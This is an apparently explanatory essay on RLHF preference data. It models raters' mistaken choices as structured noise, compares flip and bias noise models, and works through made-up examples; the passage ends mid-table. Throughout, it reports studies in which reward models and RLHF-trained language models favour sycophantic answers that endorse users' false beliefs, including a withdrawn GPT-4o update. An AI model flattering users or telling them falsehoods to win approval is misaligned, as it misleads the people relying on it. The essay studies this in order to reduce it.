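# Treating raters' mistaken preferences as structured noise in alignment data

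## Preference data and the ways a rater can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows a rater a prompt with two answers and asks which is better. The prompt, the answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair. Many thousands of pairs form a training signal, from which the model learns to write the sort of answer that raters picked. The rater may be a paid contractor, a user or another language model. The trainer is whoever turns the choices into the signal.

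Raters sometimes pick a false answer, and standard training treats those choices like all the others. One proposed remedy, from an older branch of machine learning, is to model wrong labels as noise and change the training loss to cancel their effect. Whether this can work for preference data depends on what kinds of mistakes raters make, and in some cases on whether they have made a mistake at all.

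Models can also be trained on signals other than human choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts human preferences with verifiable rewards, where a unit test or a proof checker scores the answer directly. Preferences matter most where no such checker exists, which is also where a rater has the least to check against. Preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

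### From choices to a training signal

The modern form of the method dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Raters compared one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A neural network learned to predict their choices by scoring each clip, and the agent then trained to earn a high score.

An assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. For language models it reads:

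$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r$ is the score. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, while an answer that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of comparisons and one that leads by 2 points wins about 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

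Nobody can observe $r$, so the trainer fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable weights $\phi$, by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over (the loser). The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. If 90% of raters prefer one answer to another, the loss on that comparison is lowest when the preferred answer scores $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2 points, higher. This holds whichever answer is true, because truth affects the loss only through the raters' choices.

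*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking counted as one comparison. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to earn high scores from a reward model trained on these comparisons, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

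Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the reinforcement learning problem has an exact solution: the best language model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. They read that formula backwards. Any language model is then the best one for some score, and the part of that score they cannot compute depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Putting the implied score into the reward-model loss gives:

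$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A frozen copy of the starting model gives the same answer with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The ratio of the first probability to the second, $\rho_\theta$, is how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and $\beta\log\rho_\theta$ is the implied score. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drifting from the frozen copy. The other symbols are defined as before.

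Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is largest when the model ranks the rejected answer higher. Weighting steps this way is sensible when the label is right, but it gives a wrong label extra weight if the model already favoured the better answer.

### Clean labels, observed labels and flips

The clean label of a pair is the choice a rater who knew the relevant facts would make. The observed label is the choice recorded in the dataset. The flip rate, $\varepsilon$, is the probability that the two labels differ. When it varies from pair to pair, it is usually written $\varepsilon(x)$, where $x$ now stands for the whole pair.

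Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the simplest version, in which every pair has the same $\varepsilon$, somewhere below one half. If a well-informed rater would prefer answer A with probability $p$, the dataset shows a preference for A with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that comes to 0.74. Flips therefore add to the disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model already predicts when two answers are close. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues corrected for this kind of error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make some errors however lopsided the comparison is. Half of all random answers are correct, so their assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

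The definition of a clean label is less settled than the notation suggests. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models labeling in two stages. The rater first forms a choice that expresses a true intention, and then something such as distraction or malicious tampering may flip it, with a probability that depends on the content of the pair. The paper distinguishes these causes from errors inherent in human decisions. Under this model, a rater who sincerely believes a myth and votes for it has produced a clean label. If a clean label is instead defined as the choice of someone who knew the facts, the same vote is a flip. The dataset is identical under both definitions, so the trainer has to choose between them, and a trainer who wants a truthful model needs the second.

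### Four things that go by the name of noise

Some errors are **random slips**, where the rater skims or clicks the wrong button. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a widely used Anthropic dataset, in which the prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The label marks "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of usable advice, and it is hard to believe that anyone meant it. Some raters have no view to record. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

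Slips are the easiest kind of error to deal with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors average out as labels accumulate if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. If each rater independently slips 10% of the time, a majority of three raters gets fewer than 3% of pairs wrong. Real carelessness may not fit these assumptions. In a set of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did.

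A rater with a **shared false belief** reads both answers carefully and picks the false one because it seems true. Other raters believe the same myth, so asking more of them does not help. If 70% of raters believe it, a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong even more often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about stressed or distressed raters, not misinformed ones, but their general point that a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation applies here too. Agreement between raters does not rule out this error, since two people who believe the same myth agree with each other.

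Rafailov and colleagues write in their introduction that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Their loss prevents this only if the raters who label the data do not hold the misconception themselves.

A rater with no prior opinion may be won over by a false answer because of how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write in either an authoritative or a hesitant tone, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was authoritative.

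Agreeableness can also mislead raters. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a flattering model's responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model markedly more sycophantic, and had to withdraw it within days. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. Shapira and colleagues show how a small bias of this sort can grow. The reward model learns the raters' preference for agreement, and optimization then shifts the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

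Raters can give a disagreeable assistant a low rating without preferring a false answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a user pushed wrong answers, this version stayed accurate on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the same model without the instruction, but people rated it less respectful and less satisfying. Those ratings came from conversations about policy questions such as the four-day week, where no answer is simply false. Measuring how often raters choose a false answer over a true one therefore requires separate evidence.

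Two raters who know the same facts can still choose differently because they value different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in two preference datasets by cause. Length played a part in 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, while outright errors in an answer played a part in 14% and 24%. In one example, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and a rater could prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word answer without being mistaken.

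The literature on noise does not always distinguish mistaken preferences from ambiguous ones. Chowdhury and colleagues describe noisy pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous". Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, illustrate noise with two suitable replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They grant that neither quality always comes first, but then suppose that the "true preference" is for the practical reply, so every vote for empathy counts as a potential error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more careful and treats label noise and preference ambiguity as separate problems.

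A rater's mistake can be distinguished from a rater's taste by asking whether the rater would choose differently after a second look, with the relevant facts. Raters who slipped, believed a myth, or trusted a confident tone would change their choice, so there is a clean label for a correction to recover. A rater who likes short answers would choose the same way again. "Correcting" that label would replace the rater's taste with the trainer's, and calling it noise removal would hide the change.

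Preferring a kind or short answer is not in itself an error, since such an answer can still be true and many people reasonably want both qualities. The choice is wrong when the answer contains a falsehood that the rater missed or believed. A trainer who penalizes warmth because some warm answers are false will also penalize the true ones.

A rater may know that the comforting answer is false and prefer it anyway, which is hard to classify as either error or taste. More knowledge would not change this preference, so the label is clean by the definition above. It is wrong only if the instructions put truth first, and not all instructions do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore be right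 to choose the comforting answer in the first task and the true one in the second.

### A thousand pairs

A made-up dataset lets us try each proposed correction on the same numbers. It has 1,000 preference pairs, each with one true answer, one false answer and one observed label. The trainer has told the raters to choose the true answer, so differences in taste do not affect the labels. On 800 of the pairs, the facts are easy and raters make only careless mistakes. The other 200 concern a misconception that most raters hold.

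| Pairs | Number | Raters choose the false answer | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Common misconception | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 22% | 220 |

The average flip rate is 22%, although no individual pair has that rate. Nearly two thirds of the wrong labels fall on a fifth of the pairs. The trainer doesn't have this table, only 1,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which is marked as preferred.

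This raises the questions of whether a loss can remove this noise and who supplies the knowledge needed to do so. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows the flip rate. Pan and colleagues let the rate vary with the content, accept that noisy feedback alone generally cannot determine it, and add a small set of clean labels. For the 200 misconception pairs, someone other than the raters who hold the misconception must produce those labels.

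## Checking whether rater errors favour false answers

When one answer in a pair is true and the other is false, every wrong label favours the false one. A trainer therefore can't tell from the number of wrong labels whether the errors are random or systematic, and has to check which pairs they occur in. Random errors, at any rate below one half, shrink the true answer's lead but leave it ahead on every pair. Errors are systematic if more than half of raters prefer the false answer in some pairs, or if an attractive feature of the false answer, such as agreeing with the user, makes errors more common.

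### A test with known answers

To check whether raters' errors favour false answers, the trainer needs some questions with known answers. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. One reply says this is basically right, and the other explains that muscle cannot turn into fat. These replies form a mixed pair because one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Raters compare the two without an answer key, and the trainer counts how often they prefer the false one.

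A single error count can hide a bias towards false answers. Suppose the trainer checks 100 random pairs from the made-up set of 1,000. About 22 labels will be wrong, which looks like ordinary carelessness. If the trainer instead checks 50 easy pairs and 50 misconception pairs, about 5 of the easy pairs and 35 of the misconception pairs will have wrong labels. Even with only 50 misconception pairs, the margin of error on the 70% rate is about 13 points, so the trainer can be fairly confident that most raters get these pairs wrong.

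The trainer can also ask each question twice, once with the user suggesting the wrong answer and once with the user suggesting the right one. Raters who just don't know about muscle and fat will make about as many errors in both versions, while raters who like agreement will make more when the user is wrong. If raters prefer the false answer 35% of the time in the first version and 15% in the second, the 20-point difference comes from their preference for agreement, which more knowledgeable raters might share.

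The results apply to the real training data only if the test questions resemble it. Raters are most likely to know an answer when it is settled, so the test may understate their errors on harder material.

### Agreement between raters

It would be cheaper to skip the answer key and measure how often raters agree with each other. If each rater independently picks the false answer with probability $q$, two raters agree with probability

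$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

The agreement rate stays the same when $q$ and $1-q$ are swapped, so raters agree on 82% of pairs whether they are wrong 10% or 90% of the time. On the misconception pairs above, agreement is 58%, which is low enough to mark the pairs as difficult but would be the same if 70% of raters were right.

Filtering for agreement can increase the share of labels that favour false answers. Suppose that 90% of raters believe a myth, and the trainer keeps only the pairs on which five raters are unanimous. About 59% of the pairs on this myth are kept with the false answer preferred, and almost none with the true answer preferred.

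Checking each rater against their own earlier answers has a similar limit. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check. Such checks do catch people with no settled view, and in the harm ratings they studied, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The removed raters leaned towards lower harm scores, but that doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, since harm ratings have no answer key. Carelessness alone could also produce this lean, because random clicks on a 100-point scale average about 50, which is too low for a prompt that should score 90.

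Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how a shared shift survives pooling, using illustrative numbers because they have no rater data. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain moves their preference by $\delta$, the pooled preference moves by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, that is 3 percentage points. Shared conditions also make the data less informative. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

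### What raters chose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known direct test of raters on mixed pairs. The test used 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and the rest came from GPT-4. In each prompt, the user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One answer agrees persuasively, and the other corrects the user and explains why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

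The crowdworkers usually preferred the true answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. That rating is a reasonable stand-in for how plausible people find a claim, but not a direct measure. The experiment was deliberately difficult for the crowdworkers, because each sycophantic answer was the top scorer among 4,096 attempts. It was easier than real use in one respect, since the crowdworkers were not the people who held the false belief.

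In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues looked for bias in ordinary preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so the effect of matching beliefs is modest in this data, where most pairs probably don't involve a false belief.

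Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was. The model matched human labels about 92% of the time in validation tests. They applied it to HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the user, to Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, and to Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries to capture differences in values. They measured the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

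| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. On factual questions, raters favoured the agreeable answer more strongly when the user was right than when experts disagreed, and choosing that answer when the user is right is usually correct. The 23.4% figure in Chatbot Arena is worrying because voters there often preferred answers that backed a user's bad moral claim. But raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way on the same kind of claim, so a trainer can't assume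 that errors in one dataset run in the same direction as errors in another.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that correct labels can train a reward model to favour agreement with users. If users are usually right, the model can predict raters' preferences well by scoring agreement highly, and can then do the same when a user is wrong. A noise correction would leave those labels unchanged because they are correct.

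The evidence that raters prefer flattery is weaker than often assumed. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets, one of which uses labels from AI. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and hedging than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the assumptions behind the user's question. The clearest preference was therefore for a gentle manner, which is compatible with telling the truth.

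In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers. A language model rewrote an answer to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy, so that both versions would carry any side effects of rewriting. The researchers collected three human judgments on each of 100 such pairs, and people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. Many of the questions asked for opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, so the experiment measures whether people prefer flattery, not whether they prefer false answers.

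Together, these studies suggest that people probably don't have a general preference for agreeable falsehoods. But raters do lean towards false answers on some material, especially where the falsehood is plausible and well argued, so they have to be tested on that material separately.

### Why the direction matters more than the rate

A small group of pairs on which most raters prefer the wrong answer can do more damage than many scattered errors. Shapira and colleagues explain why, first by describing how the reward affects the model's behaviour and then how the raters' choices affect the reward.

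Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let $A = 1$ if an answer endorses the belief and $A = 0$ if it corrects it. Recall that ideal RLHF reweights the starting model's answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. (The paper writes $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity.) The probability of endorsing the false belief then changes by exactly

$$P_{\text{after}}(A=1) - P_{\text{before}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

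where the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers get more weight, on average, than correcting ones. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than every correction, and $\beta = 1$. Agreement rises to 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it rises to 65%. A starting model that never endorses the belief is safe, because $A$ doesn't vary and the covariance is zero.

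Under weak optimization, whether the model shifts towards agreeing or correcting depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. The direction is harder to predict under strong optimization, because a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the averages and reverse it.

Next, the reward has to come from somewhere. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can directly set the gap between the two groups, so Shapira and colleagues summarize the raters' bias on a prompt with a mixed-pair statistic:

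$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer, $y_0$ is a random correcting answer, and $P$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_1$. $B(x)$ is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If the raters' choices fit that model and the trainer has unlimited data, the mean reward gap equals $B(x)$, and the reward favours agreement exactly when $B(x)$ is positive.

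The made-up pairs illustrate how this affects training. We assume that the reward model fits each group perfectly, that all false answers to a prompt share one score and all true answers another, and that the starting model gives the false answer 30% of the time. For reference, the first row uses a different dataset, in which raters are wrong on 40% of comparisons of every kind.

| Pairs | Raters choose the false answer | $B$ | False answers after training, $\beta = 1$ | False answers after training, $\beta = 0.5$ |
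|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly scattered errors | 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 16% |
| Easy | 10% | −2.20 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Common misconception | 70% | +0.85 | 50% | 70% |

The first dataset makes the model more truthful on every prompt even though 40% of its labels are wrong, and stronger optimization helps. The set of 1,000 pairs has an error rate of only 22%, but training on it makes the model less truthful on the 200 misconception pairs, and stronger optimization makes this worse. Extra labels can make up for the signal lost to scattered errors, but not for a misconception that raters share.

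Because $B$ averages log-odds, counting wins can give the wrong sign for $B$. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction. To estimate $B$, the trainer needs several raters per pair or a model that pools similar pairs, because a single vote gives a win rate of 0 or 1, and so log-odds of minus or plus infinity.

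Real choices won't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward still favours agreement if

$$B(x) > \frac{\eta}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\eta$ is the reward model's average error in predicting win probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $B$ must exceed about 0.22, which corresponds to agreement winning about 55% of the time. Below that threshold the sign is uncertain. They construct a case in which $B$ is 0.32 and the reward gap is nonetheless slightly negative.

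Balancing the political or factual content of the data doesn't remove this bias, because $B$ can be positive both for users who believe a claim and for users who deny it. The reward model then learns to agree with both. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. The larger gaps in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where raters are users or play the part of one, are consistent with this, but those datasets differ from Community Alignment in many other ways.

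### What reward models score highly

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on reward models, not on raters. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

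Training would push the wrong way on 30–40% of prompts, which is a lot, but it doesn't follow that raters preferred the false answer on that many. The reward models may have overgeneralized from correct labels. Style may also explain part of the gap, because the instructions that produced agreement also made the tone more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment.

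They then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger $N$ means stronger optimization. Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and drew new answers from a different model. Where the gap favoured agreement, sycophancy rose with $N$, and where it favoured correction, sycophancy fell. A version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it. This is good evidence for the first step of the theory, from reward to behaviour. The second step, from raters to reward, still rests on the mathematics. (The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would stop the growth.)

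Other experiments show that models' preferences can differ greatly from people's. On the flattery pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while humans chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often as humans did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs. Across the study's five features, which included length and jargon, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A trainer who replaces human raters with a language model should therefore repeat the known-answer test on that model.

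Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments, to score responses to common misconceptions. It scored the sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure could overstate the model's preference for false answers, because the sycophantic answer was detailed and persuasive while the plain correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually ranked the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the sycophantic answer first 45% of the time.

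Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects, and in some tests it reduced sycophancy. The most informative test used a model instructed to be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the selection was made by an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the model had written at least one truthful answer, but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

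## Choosing a noise model

Every correction for noisy labels starts from a noise model, an assumption about how clean labels turn into observed ones. Let $a$ and $b$ be the first and second answers in a pair. A well-informed rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $p$, and the dataset records a preference for $a$ with probability $q$. Four main noise models describe how $q$ relates to $p$.

**Uniform flips** have the same rate on every pair, so $q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$, as in the first section.

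**Asymmetric flips** have one rate, $\varepsilon_1$, when the first answer is better and another, $\varepsilon_2$, when the second is:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_1)\,p + \varepsilon_2\,(1-p)$$

A rater who often clicks the first answer without reading has a low $\varepsilon_1$ and a high $\varepsilon_2$.

**Feature-dependent flips** have a rate that varies with the content of the pair, $x$:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon(x))\,p + \varepsilon(x)\,(1-p)$$

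The made-up set of 1,000 pairs fits this model, because its misconception pairs have a much higher rate than its easy ones.

A **bias term** changes the rater's score instead of flipping the finished choice:

$$q = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b) + w\,(f(a) - f(b))\big)$$

Here $f$ measures a feature of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user, and $w$ is how many points one unit of that feature is worth to the rater.

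The three flip models are special cases of a formula in which $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ can both vary with the content. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies this formula for ordinary classification and requires the two rates to sum to less than 1 on every example. If they sum to exactly 1, then $q = \varepsilon_2$ whatever $p$ is, so the label carries no information about the clean preference.

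### Why the order of the answers drops out

Asymmetric flips make mistakes in one direction more common than in the other, but the direction is only a position on the screen, so they don't model raters who lean towards false answers. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training loss under asymmetric noise equals the loss under uniform noise at an averaged rate.

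1. Swapping the two answers in a pair changes the sign of $r(a) - r(b)$, because a reward model scores each answer separately. It also changes the label from "first" to "second". The two changes cancel, so the loss on the pair stays the same. This holds for DPO too, since its implied scores also belong to single answers.
2. Now toss a coin for each pair and swap the answers on heads. The total loss stays the same, and the better answer now comes first in half of the pairs.
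3. Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs that had the better answer first before the swapping. Among pairs that have it first now, a share $\pi$ had it there all along and carry the error rate $\varepsilon_1$, while the rest got there by a swap and carry $\varepsilon_2$. Their combined error rate is $\pi\varepsilon_1 + (1-\pi)\varepsilon_2$. The pairs that now have the better answer second contain the same mixture, so their error rate is the same.

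In the paper's example, $\pi = 0.8$, $\varepsilon_1 = 0$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.5$, so the averaged rate is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Out of 1,000 such pairs, 800 have the better answer first, with no errors, and 200 have it second, with 100 errors. After the swapping, the two groups have 500 pairs each, with about 50 errors in each group. Nishimori and colleagues use the result to extend symmetric losses, a family of noise-robust losses, to asymmetric noise.

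The result holds only if the order of the answers is arbitrary. Nishimori and colleagues motivate asymmetric noise with an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's, regardless of quality. Suppose the numbers are those above but GPT-4's answer always comes first, so the order matches which model wrote each answer. Swapping still brings the error rate to 10% in both positions, but all 100 errors remain on the 200 pairs where the older model did better, and the labels on those pairs are no better than chance. Uniform noise has to be spread evenly over the content as well as the positions, so this noise isn't uniform.

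The same applies to errors that favour falsehood. If the true answer is equally likely to come first or second, raters who believe a myth make as many mistakes in one position as in the other, and both error rates on the made-up set are 22%. Always putting the true answer first wouldn't help, because $\varepsilon_2$, the error rate when the true answer comes second, would never apply, and the trainer would already need to know which answers were true. The asymmetry in these errors depends on what the answers say, so the noise model has to describe them using features of the content.

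### Flips and bias

Feature-dependent flip models use the content of the answers, but in practice they often ignore which answer has more of a given feature. Xu and colleagues predict the flip rate from the average and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, and of the model's probabilities and implied scores for them. They chose these features so that swapping the answers doesn't change the prediction. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) likewise assumes that the flip rate is the same in either order. This is reasonable because the order is arbitrary, but an absolute difference doesn't show which answer was longer.

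A rater who always picks the longer answer is right whenever the better answer is longer and wrong whenever it is shorter. Two pairs might each contain a 50-word answer and a 350-word answer, with the better answer being the long one in the first pair and the short one in the second. A flip rate that depends only on the size of the difference in length must be the same for both pairs, although the real rates are 0% and 100%. If the two cases are equally common, the best fit is 50%, which amounts to discarding the labels. A bias term with a large weight $w$ on length describes this rater almost perfectly.

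A flip rate could also describe this rater if it depended on whether the true answer was the shorter one, but the trainer can't calculate that rate without knowing which answer is true. When the first answer is longer, the rater has $\varepsilon_1 = 0$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1$. These rates sum to 1, the case that Menon and colleagues rule out, so even a trainer who knew them could not recover the truth from these labels alone.

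Most raters will have a milder preference for length. Suppose the true answer deserves a 2-point lead, the rater adds 1 point for every extra 100 words, and the answers differ in length by 300 words.

| Chance of choosing the true answer | True answer is longer | True answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed rater | 88% | 88% |
| Rater with the length bias | 99% | 27% |
| Best flip rate based on the size of the gap (33%) | 63% | 63% |

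The flip model matches the average but is wrong in both cases. No flip rate could produce the 99%, because flips can only move $q$ from $p$ towards $1-p$. A bias can make the true answer more popular than it should be, so it also affects labels that happen to be correct.

Researchers already use bias terms in simulations and in the analysis of real votes. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased teacher by taking a true reward over 20 features and tilting it in a random direction. A larger tilt makes more of the teacher's labels disagree with the true reward. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French site where people compare two models' answers. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with the difference between the answers on each presentation feature, such as formatting, so that models don't get higher ratings simply because their answers have a more attractive layout.

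A bias is harder to notice than flips. A rater with a bias term makes exactly the choices that an unbiased rater with the score $r + wf$ would make, so the reward model can fit the data perfectly and learn the bias as part of the score. Suppose $f$ is 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The statistic $B$ from Shapira and colleagues then equals the average gap in $r$ (endorsement minus correction) plus $w$. If informed raters would choose the correction 90% of the time, the gap in $r$ is −2.2, and any $w$ above 2.2 makes the reward favour agreement. Uniform flips can be detected because they cap win rates, which a plain Bradley–Terry model does not. With a flip rate of 10%, even an excellent answer can't win more than 90% of its comparisons.

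The size of the bias can also vary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the whole score depend on the rater's state, such as stress, and average the resulting probabilities over all states. A single $w$ is then an approximation, but it may be good enough if most raters lean the same way.

### Kinds of feature-dependent noise

Li and colleagues describe five families of feature-dependent flips. Their raters compare two recordings of a simulated robot's movements rather than text, so the last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for language models.

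| Family | Labels that flip | Equivalent in text |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Pairs of similar recordings | Two nearly identical summaries |
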